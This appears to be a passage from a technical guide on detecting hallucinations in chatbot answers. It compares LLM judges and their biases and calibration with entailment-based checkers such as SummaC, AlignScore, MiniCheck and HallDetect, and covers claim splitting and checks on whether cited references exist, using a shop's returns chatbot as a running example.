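*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much graded examples help a language-model judge. Its method, FaithJudge, gives the judge other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked each hallucination, labelled it and linked it to the relevant part of the source.

They tested it on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, written by ten language models. Its creators chose articles on which existing detectors had often disagreed, so scores on it are lower than on ordinary traffic. For each summary, the judge received the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries flagged and the share of sound summaries passed. Guessing scores 50%. The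 zero-shot column gives each judge's best result from three standard prompts.

| Judge | Zero-shot | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The examples added between 9 and 15 points for five of the judges and nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B is smaller and gained 14 points, so size doesn't explain the exception.

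The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, missed 74 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations and flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. Giving it more examples made it catch more hallucinations but also raise slightly more false alarms. Its verdicts were nearly evenly split on summaries with "benign" additions, which are true but not in the article, and it flagged 34 of 84. The main scores exclude these summaries and another 67 that annotators found questionable.

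Majority voting did not help here. A vote among Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o scored 80.7%. Adding o3-mini-high lowered the score to 80.2%, below that of o3-mini-high alone. On some of the other datasets that Tamber and colleagues tried, a vote among three judges scored higher than each of its members alone.

FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles. It is less suited to monitoring, where the sources usually haven't been annotated. The shop is an exception because its chatbot uses the same policy for every question, so staff could mark ten past answers in an afternoon and put them in the judge's prompt.

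### Biases in judges

Researchers have mostly studied judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. A monitor usually grades one answer at a time, so *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second, matters mainly when an operator compares two versions of a chatbot. Biases towards long, neatly formatted or familiar-sounding answers could also affect grades given to single answers.

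Estimates of position bias vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gave 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight model families and found that swapping the answers changed 55.4% of verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, but the two answers in that test were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict.

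The findings on length also depend on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length between the two answers, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik wrote pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short answer from the share for the long one. This difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards the shorter answer. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding better, because length and quality can vary together in ordinary pairs.

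Formatting had a larger effect. On the same scale, the models' preference for headings and lists over plain prose with the same content ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, so better readability does not fully explain the models' preference.

*Own-family preference* is harder to measure, since a judge may favour its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge, comparing, for example, the support Qwen's answers got from a Qwen judge with the support they got from the other judges. The own-family judge gave 3.4 points more support to Llama's answers, 8.4 more to Gemma's and 6.7 more on average. A simpler comparison within each judge's own verdicts would have put the preference at 16 points for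 Qwen and about zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the preference shrank by 61%, though that does not prove that familiar wording caused it.

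The bias also appears when a judge grades one answer against a list of criteria, as a monitor does. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the small model Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction. It may also be lower when judges check claims against a source. When Tamber and colleagues had three models count hallucinations in one another's answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, while the other two ranked it first.

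### Remedies

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judge calls and discards any real preference in pairs where the verdict changes. Soumik tested nine remedies against human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The most successful added a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%, the highest of any set-up. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised agreement by 7.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4, a more useful result for a monitor that grades single answers. Using a judge from a different model family than the chatbot is another inexpensive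 precaution.

Asking the same question again is a poor test of a judge. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, was also the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. They recommend measuring repeatability and position bias together, on at least two datasets, and correcting agreement with human labels for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

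κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. The hypothetical detector in the first section agreed with the human labels on 85% of claims. Because most claims were sound and most verdicts were "not flagged", chance would produce 65% agreement, so κ is only (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57.

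### Calibrated scores

Setting a threshold requires a score as well as a verdict. The judge can output a confidence score, or a program can read the probability the model assigned to the word "yes". A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the judge is right, so of 100 answers given a hallucination probability of 0.8, about 80 should contain a hallucination. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make calibrated probabilities wrong.

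The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |mean probability in bin *i* − share hallucinated in bin *i*|

TypeSafe released a judge called Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It is trained for calibration. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the aim is for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct 80% of the time.

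In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of AI misbehaviour, including six on hallucination. With one general question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886, and more specific questions barely improved it. Its calibration error was 0.047 across all the benchmarks combined, but 0.168 within a typical benchmark. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of 0.074 there by chance.

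The pooled figure is misleading because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a judge gives an average hallucination probability of 0.3 for each of two products with equal traffic, and the true rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The average is correct for the combined traffic but off by 0.1 for each product. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's average was typically off by about 0.125 in this way. Setting the threshold with ten labelled answers raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but most of that gain came from benchmarks with unverified labels. On benchmarks with verified labels, the new threshold did slightly worse than the default of 0.5.

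Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. The median accuracy was 79% on all verdicts and 93% on the more confident half. In a separate test, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that 12% to 21% of Jev's mistakes in comparing answers had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% to 41% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On free-form prose with no reference text, every language-model judge they tried was about as accurate as guessing but still confident.

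Labelled data can correct a judge's scores after it has graded the answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a calibration error within a group, such as pairs in which one answer is longer, and adjusts the scores until they are approximately calibrated in all the groups at once. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to find a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit the operator chooses. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system searches the web for evidence, and if that isn't enough, it passes the answer to a person. The error limit is guaranteed only if new answers resemble the labelled ones.

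### Choosing between them

The table compares LettuceDetect with two judges. The judges' figures come from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-6 Astra reason briefly and return only a verdict. A judge that also wrote out its reasons would be slower and more expensive.

| | LettuceDetect | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30–60 answers a second on one chip | 1.89 seconds per verdict (median) | 0.15 seconds per verdict (median) |
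| Cost | The operator's own hardware | $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts | $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts |
| Explanation | Highlighted words | Reasons, if the prompt asks for them | None |
| Labels needed | Thousands for training | None to start, some to test it | None to start, some to set the threshold |

Checking 100,000 answers would cost about $1,200 with GPT-6 Astra and about $4 with Jev. Jev's accuracy was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra's at checking answers against evidence, but that test used HaluEval's artificial errors, so the gap could be different on real ones. Jev trailed by 7 to 28 points on specialist knowledge, code, mathematics and logic, where the judge has to work something out. Checking an answer about a returns policy can also require this, for example when the answer turns "30 days from delivery" into a date.

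A small classifier is the better choice when traffic is heavy, the check must finish before the user sees the answer, and the answers resemble the training data. It also suits an operator whose documents must stay on its own hardware, since it runs on a single chip. Tamber and colleagues found that a classifier with 110 million parameters averaged 67.1% balanced accuracy over four datasets when it checked summaries claim by claim. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 70 times larger, reached 67.8% when judging the same claims. The best large judge, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4% on whole summaries.

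A shop with 300 questions a day should start with a judge, because it doesn't have the thousands of labelled answers needed to train a classifier, and GPT-6 Astra would check all its traffic for less than $4 a day. If the traffic grows, the shop could train its own classifier on the verdicts that staff have checked.

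## How does an entailment check decide whether a source supports an answer?

An entailment check compares an answer with its source claim by claim, using a *natural language inference* (NLI) model. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither (*neutral*). The source is the premise and each claim is a hypothesis, so the three labels mean that the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't mention it. NLI models learn from large public collections of labelled sentence pairs, so the shop could use one without labelling any answers itself.

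Like the trained classifiers described earlier, an NLI model can detect changes that barely affect embedding similarity. The first version of HHEM, a detector from the software company Vectara, scores a source and a claim from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). In Vectara's example, the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the claim is "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The pair scores about 0.003, although the two sentences contain the same words. The order of the texts matters because entailment can hold in one direction only. "The shop refunds all items" entails "The shop refunds books", but not the reverse. Checking entailment in both directions can identify answers with the same meaning, as a later section explains.

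Most entailment checks follow five steps.

1. Split the source into passages.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Score every claim against every passage with the NLI model.
4. For each claim, keep the score of the passage that supports it best.
5. Combine the claim scores into one score for the answer.

### SummaC: scoring sentence by sentence

Early attempts skipped the first two steps and gave the NLI model the whole document and the whole summary. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of these attempts was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes this to a mismatch in length, since NLI models had learned mostly from single sentences. In its example, an NLI model given a whole four-sentence document and a whole three-sentence summary assigned the summary an entailment probability of 0.91, even though the summary's last sentence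 was unsupported.

SummaC scores each pair of sentences separately.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The summary's score is the average of the bottom row, 0.67. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985. The bottom row also shows staff which sentence to look at.

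Taking only the best score means that a single mistake by the NLI model is enough to pass an unsupported claim. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support in any one passage, and its mistakes are independent. With 30 passages, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A second version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column of scores. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges and gives each range a learned weight. On six sets of news summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the best-score version and 61.3% for an NLI model that checked whole texts.

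The benefit of splitting depended on the NLI model's training data. For a model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, splitting both texts into sentences raised the best-score version's result from 56.4% to 70.3%. When the training data also included VitaminC, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia edits, the result was 72.1% with or without splitting. Passages also need to be at least as long as the text they are meant to support. Comparing single document sentences with a whole summary gave poor results, since one sentence rarely supports everything in it.

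### AlignScore and HHEM: longer passages and broader training

AlignScore, released in 2023, kept SummaC's best-score rule but used longer passages. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, keeps each sentence's highest score against any chunk, and averages those scores. A chunk of that length can hold several related sentences, so the model can combine them. AlignScore was also trained on broader data, with 4.7 million pairs of a source and a claim converted from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection.

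Training AlignScore on more data did not make it robust. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, tested it on a passage giving the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 feet. A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. A claim that misspelled Marie Louise, Napoleon's wife, as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. Wang and colleagues removed poor examples from the training data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a newer encoder on about a tenth as much data. The new model's average AUROC over four benchmarks was 83.1%, compared with AlignScore's 79.6%. It scored the claim with "2000 ft" at 0.86 and the one with the misspelled name at 0.44.

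HHEM usually gives one score to a whole answer. Vectara trained the first version on NLI data and then on three datasets for fact-checking and paraphrase detection. That version could process only 512 tokens for the source and answer combined. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes a successor that accepts much longer texts and takes 0.6 seconds to check 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card.

Vectara illustrates the improvement with a short text about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't name its director or writer. A summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film, which is true, and that he wrote it with Vanessa Taylor, though he wrote it alone. The source supports neither claim. The old model gave the summary a score of 0.98, and the new one gives it 0.26. Vectara treats any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, so only the new model flags the summary.

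### MiniCheck: training data that requires joining evidence

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) argues that earlier checkers missed individual facts in claims with several parts and performed poorly when the evidence for a fact was spread over several sentences.

One example is an interview about airlines. The first speaker says airlines blame the weather and labour disputes, which they consider outside their control. The second replies "Weather, I understand", but tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. According to a summary of the interview, airlines consider both beyond their control "but experts disagree". This is partly unsupported because the second speaker disagrees only about labour. To find the error, a checker has to consider both topics and combine the two speakers' remarks.

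Few existing training examples were this difficult, so Tang and colleagues had language models write new ones. One of their two methods starts from a claim written by a person.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact "Anna can still return her kettle" (an invented example), they could be "Anna's kettle arrived ten days ago" and "The shop accepts returns for a month after delivery".
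3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, without stating the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again but leaves out one sentence, such as the kettle's delivery date. If GPT-4 confirms that the remaining evidence no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an unsupported example.
5. A program pairs the documents with shorter claims made from subsets of the facts. Any shorter claim that omits the affected fact is still supported.

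The same claim therefore appears with two nearly identical documents and opposite labels. To learn the difference, a model has to check each fact and use both sentences, because the topic and vocabulary don't distinguish the documents.

The other method starts from real documents, because invented ones may not resemble the texts the checker will be used on. GPT-4 summarises a section of a document in one sentence, and GPT-3.5 splits that sentence into facts. A program then deletes one sentence of the section at a time, and a language model checks which facts still have support. If any fact in a claim loses support, the whole claim is labelled "unsupported". The method also pairs each summary with other sections of the same document, which may support some of its facts indirectly.

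The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters, was trained on these and 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing NLI collection. Its balanced accuracy over ten datasets of labelled claims was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck labels claims only as supported or unsupported, because contradictions were rare in the test data. An operator who wants to treat a contradiction more seriously than a claim the source doesn't mention needs a different model.

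### Splitting the answer into claims

SummaC and AlignScore treat each sentence of an answer as a claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller unit. It splits short biographies written by language models into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those would be partly wrong.

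For an answer with *n* facts, the score is simply the share that the source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / *n*

A model's FActScore is its average score over all the questions it answers. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia. The measure gives every fact equal weight and doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists three requirements for a claim split from an answer: it must keep the original meaning, be verifiable, and make sense without the surrounding text. A language model usually does the splitting, and the claims it produces can fail any of these requirements.

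The splitter must keep qualifiers, because dropping one can change a claim's meaning. If it drops "opened" from "Opened software is not refundable", the result is "Software is not refundable", which the shop's policy doesn't support. In the airline example, "Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control" must not become "Weather is beyond airlines' control", because the source reports the airlines' argument without endorsing it. The splitter must also keep conditions and words such as "usually".

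Some sentences, such as "I hope this helps", make no factual claim to verify. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything in an answer as a claim, including examples and hypothetical cases, can unfairly lower the answer's score. A separate step can remove such material before the check.

Each claim should be *independent*, meaning that it can be understood without the surrounding text. In "They arrive within 5 working days", the splitter has to replace "They" with "Refunds". Replacing a pronoun isn't always enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Another athlete named Ann Jansson did win one. If the splitter only replaces the pronoun, the claim becomes "Ann Jansson was a medallist…", which a page about the other athlete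 supports, so the claim also has to specify the footballer.

Adding too much context to a claim can also cause false alarms. If the claim includes the footballer's date of birth and her club, the check will fail on any page that omits them, even if the page supports the rest. Gunjal and Durrett recommend adding only what identifies the subject, preferably something that most sources mention, such as a profession. When they checked two standard prompts for adding context, 1.7% of claims from one and 9.6% from the other contained needless facts that could cause a false alarm.

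They also tested whether added context helps the checker, using 726 claims about people who share a name. The checker was right on 68.7% of claims without added context and on 73.4% to 76.2% with it, depending on the prompt. Most of these claims were supported. On the unsupported ones, accuracy was only 22% without context and 39% with the best prompt, so even with context, pages about namesakes misled the checker on most unsupported claims.

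### When splitting helps

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can stay whole or become separate claims about the medal, the event and the year. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method produced about 20 claims per biography and another about 33. Very small claims can inflate an answer's score. For example, if the 5-day period in "Refunds arrive within 5 working days" is wrong, splitting the sentence could still yield two supported claims, "The shop gives refunds" and "Refunds arrive within a fixed period", alongside the wrong one.

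Claims that are too large cause the opposite problem. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checker often passed a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

Splitting sentences into claims may not improve a good checker's accuracy. Tang and colleagues split each test sentence into claims, usually two to four, and passed the sentence only if every claim passed. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points of balanced accuracy and AlignScore gained 1.1, while MiniCheck's best model lost 1.4. Splitting also took two to four times as much computation. Adding context didn't help on this benchmark either, probably because the documents were already about the right subject. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the text and the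 strength of the checker.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller claims raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When every smaller claim received the same evidence as the original, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset F1 fell by 0.07.

Splitting the answer into claims may still be useful in a monitor, because a verdict on each claim shows staff which one is wrong. The shop's answer has four short sentences with one claim each, so splitting it by sentence would be enough.

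### Finding evidence when there is no source

When a chatbot answers from memory, the monitor has to find a source itself. Min and colleagues use Wikipedia, which they chose as a source that users would trust. For each claim, a search model finds the most relevant passages. A language model then receives the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?". An NLI model could do this last step instead.

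Giving the model passages to check against makes a large difference. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it estimated that 82% of the facts were correct, while human checkers put the figure at 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, it estimated 48%. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported facts that it accepted.

Min and colleagues' best method came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each of the three models they tested. The score is an average, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. An accurate average is useful for comparing models, but a monitor depends on individual verdicts. The method that best estimated ChatGPT's average was worse at judging single facts than the method that overestimated it.

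Splitting an answer into claims is most useful with retrieval, because each claim can have its own search. But the number of checks grows quickly. According to Tang and colleagues, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks. A shop could reduce this number by searching only its own help pages and product listings.

### Combining the scores

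Suppose an answer contains ten claims. Nine have an entailment score of 0.95 and one has 0.05. The average is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86

so the answer passes a threshold of 0.8 despite the bad claim. The minimum is 0.05, which fails. The *geometric mean*, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, lies in between at 0.71 and also fails.

The table adds a longer answer with nineteen claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05.

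| Rule | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.86, passes | 0.905, passes |
| Geometric mean | 0.71, fails | 0.82, passes |
| Minimum | 0.05, fails | 0.05, fails |

Either mean can hide an error in a long answer. Taking the minimum avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely as the answer gets longer. If the checker wrongly fails 5% of sound claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of sound answers with ten claims and 64% of those with twenty. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm. A monitor that blocks whole answers may need a stricter threshold for failing a claim than one that only highlights it for the reader.

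### HallDetect: one contradiction is enough

Oukelmoun and colleagues designed the detector HallDetect to catch a single bad claim. A small language model copies up to ten claims from the answer, so a long answer is only partly checked. The researchers instruct the model not to correct or rephrase the claims, because a corrected claim would pass the check while the user still saw the error. The unchecked claims are probably the later ones, and Min and colleagues found that errors become more common later in a biography.

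HallDetect splits the source at five scales: whole, and in 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, or up to 31 overlapping passages. An NLI model with 435 million parameters scores each claim against every passage. The claim's score is

*s* = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

where the two probabilities can come from different passages. The hallucination score for an answer with *n* claims is

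1 − (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

and HallDetect flags the answer if this is 0.5 or more. If any claim scores 0 or less, the hallucination score is automatically 1.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news story in which a city council approves a light-rail extension. The mayor praises the plan and a council member votes against it, but a summary claims that the mayor opposed it. The sentence about the mayor's praise contradicts the claim with a probability of 0.86, while the best supporting passage reaches 0.18. The claim scores −0.68, so HallDetect flags the whole summary. A check of the full text could miss the error because the story mentions opposition to the plan.

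HallDetect was tested on four benchmarks in three versions, each using a different small model to extract the claims. The ranges below cover the three versions, and the last column gives the F1 of the same NLI model applied to whole texts.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (news summaries) | 58–64% | 96–100% | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 21–22% | 82–95% | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
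| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 53–62% | 86–95% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 31–51% | 89–98% | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

HallDetect missed few hallucinations but raised many false alarms. On dialogue summaries, almost four in five of its flags were wrong. On news summaries, the whole-text check had a precision of 83% but found only 52% of the hallucinated summaries. The comparison doesn't show whether HallDetect's higher recall came from splitting the answer or the source, because the whole-text check split neither.

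HallDetect's lead over other methods that take little compute was sometimes small. A check that compares repeated answers scored 0.69 to 0.73 on the news summaries. On PubMedQA, the fixed similarity threshold described earlier scored 0.60, better than one version of HallDetect and worse than the other two. The same small models did much worse as judges on the news summaries, with F1 between 0.32 and 0.59, but they were compressed models from 2024. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck or SummaC, the methods most similar to it.

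### The returns example

The shop's policy has three sentences, so each can serve as a passage. The splitter first has to resolve "This" in claim 4, so that the claim reads "The shop's returns policy follows section 4 of the Consumer Returns Act 2019". The results in the table are invented but plausible. A claim counts as supported if its highest entailment probability is above 0.5, contradicted if its highest contradiction probability is above 0.5, and otherwise not mentioned.

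| Claim | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 30 days to return | 0.96 | 0.02 | +0.94 | Supported |
| 2. Refund in 5 working days | 0.06 | 0.81 | −0.75 | Contradicted |
| 3. Store credit for software | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | Not mentioned |
| 4. Invented Act | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 | Not mentioned |

For claim 3, a model might classify the policy's rule on opened software as a contradiction, and the 0.38 reflects that possibility. A refund that arrives on the fourth day would satisfy both claim 2 and the policy, so a strict NLI model could return "neutral" for claim 2 instead, though the claim would fail with either label.

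The average entailment score is 0.27 and the minimum is 0.02, so both rules flag the answer. HallDetect's rule flags it too, because two claims score below 0.

### Why "not mentioned" is the hardest verdict

One passage is enough to support or contradict a claim, but the check can conclude that a source doesn't mention the claim only if it finds nothing relevant in any passage. It also gives this result if the search missed the right passage or if splitting the answer into claims distorted this one.

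The neutral label also carries less information than the other two. Laban and colleagues trained versions of SummaC that each used only one of the three NLI probabilities. With one NLI model, the neutral-only version scored 55.8%, not far above guessing, while the entailment-only and contradiction-only versions each scored 69.2%. With their best NLI model the gap was smaller, 71.2% to 74.4%. The neutral label is probably less informative because it covers very different cases. A sentence about delivery vans is neutral towards claim 3, and so is a sentence about software refunds that doesn't mention store credit.

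Under HallDetect's rule, a contradicted claim gets a clearly negative score. An unmentioned claim has low probabilities for both entailment and contradiction, so its score is close to 0 and a tiny difference can change its sign. If the invented Act scored +0.01 and were the only error in an answer with nine sound claims at 0.94, the hallucination score would be 0.40 and the answer would pass. If the Act scored −0.01 instead, the hallucination score would be 1 and the answer would fail. A monitor can avoid this by also failing any claim whose highest entailment probability is low, whatever its contradiction probability.

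Sometimes a claim's absence from a source is evidence against it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts in biographies by Perplexity, a search-based chatbot. In seven cases, the annotators had rejected a fact because the person's Wikipedia page would have mentioned it if it were true. One biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. This reasoning works only if the source is complete. The annotators also rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does.

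The shop's policy should list all of its refund periods, so if a claim gives one that isn't there, that counts against the claim. The policy isn't meant to list every law that applies to the shop, so its not mentioning claim 4 is weaker evidence against that claim.

### Evidence that needs some reasoning

The best-passage rule can fail when no single passage is enough to support the answer. Suppose one page of the shop's website says that sale items follow the standard returns policy, and another says that the standard period is 30 days. The answer "You can return sale items within 30 days" needs both statements. Larger passages help only if the two sentences are close together. Tang and colleagues suggest joining documents before the check, but their test data didn't require evidence from widely separated places, so MiniCheck's accuracy on such cases is unknown.

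Exceptions cause the reverse error. For the claim "You can return opened software for a refund within 30 days", the policy's first sentence, about returning items within 30 days, might give an entailment score of 0.80. A check that uses only the highest entailment score would pass the claim. HallDetect also subtracts the highest contradiction score. If the sentence about opened software gave a contradiction score of 0.95, the claim would score −0.15 and fail. Recording both probabilities is therefore useful for any source that states general rules and then lists exceptions.

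Checking some claims requires arithmetic. "Refunds arrive within two weeks" agrees with the policy's 10 working days if there are no public holidays. Confirming this means multiplying two weeks by five working days per week. An NLI model produces its probabilities without writing out any steps, and AlignScore failed on "2000 ft" even though the number was unchanged. Having a program convert and compare the quantities is safer, as is sending such claims to a judge that can reason step by step.

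*Background knowledge.* The policy doesn't mention antivirus programs, but most readers would conclude from it that an opened antivirus disc is not refundable, because they know that antivirus programs are software. Entailment depends on what a reader would conclude, so it allows for common knowledge, but there is no sharp line between common knowledge and an unsupported addition. Laban and colleagues count even accurate background information as inconsistent with the source. Vectara is similarly strict in its test, where it prompts models to summarise without inferring anything or using their own knowledge.

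A strict check will flag some helpful answers, and a lenient one may accept a claim because the checker learned it in training. The shop can avoid some of these errors by adding the missing facts to its policy, such as a list of the products that count as software, so that the check has a sentence to compare the claim with.

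## How can a monitor tell that a cited reference exists?

The monitor can't tell from the returns policy whether the "Consumer Returns Act 2019" cited in claim 4 of the shop's answer exists, so it has to check another source.

In an *existence check*, the monitor extracts the reference from the answer, searches a record of real items, and tests whether any result matches closely enough. The record is a publication index for papers, the web for links, and a database of decisions for court cases. A match shows that the item exists, but not that it supports the claim it is cited for. A failed search doesn't prove that the reference is fabricated, because the record may be incomplete or the monitor may have extracted the reference incorrectly.

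### Papers: searching for the title

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a five-step procedure to check 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for titles that don't exist.

1. A program extracts each reference from the paper and separates it into fields, including the title.
2. The program looks up the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic publications. It accepts a result if the two titles are similar enough as strings of characters, which allows for small spelling differences. This leaves 4.9% of references unmatched.
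3. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, goes through the unmatched references and removes those that are probably not academic works. The unmatched share falls to 2.33%.
4. The researchers extract the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeat the index search. The share falls to 1.54%.
5. A search of Google Scholar covers works missing from the index. It clears a title if there is a clearly matching record, or if several papers consistently cite a work of that name. The references left over form the final unmatched set.

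A monitor that stopped after step 2 would raise about three times as many flags as one that stopped after the cleaning in steps 3 and 4. Most of the extra flags would fall on non-academic sources and badly extracted titles.

Even the final set contains real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't count every unmatched reference as a hallucination. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they treat that earlier level as the error rate of their own method. Only the excess above it counts as hallucinated:

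hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 references had no match in 2022 and 890 have none now (both figures are invented). The excess is 390, or 0.39%, which is the estimate for arXiv in August 2025. Anyone who flagged all 890 as fabricated would be wrong about more than half of them, even if the estimate of 390 is accurate.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
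|---|---|---|
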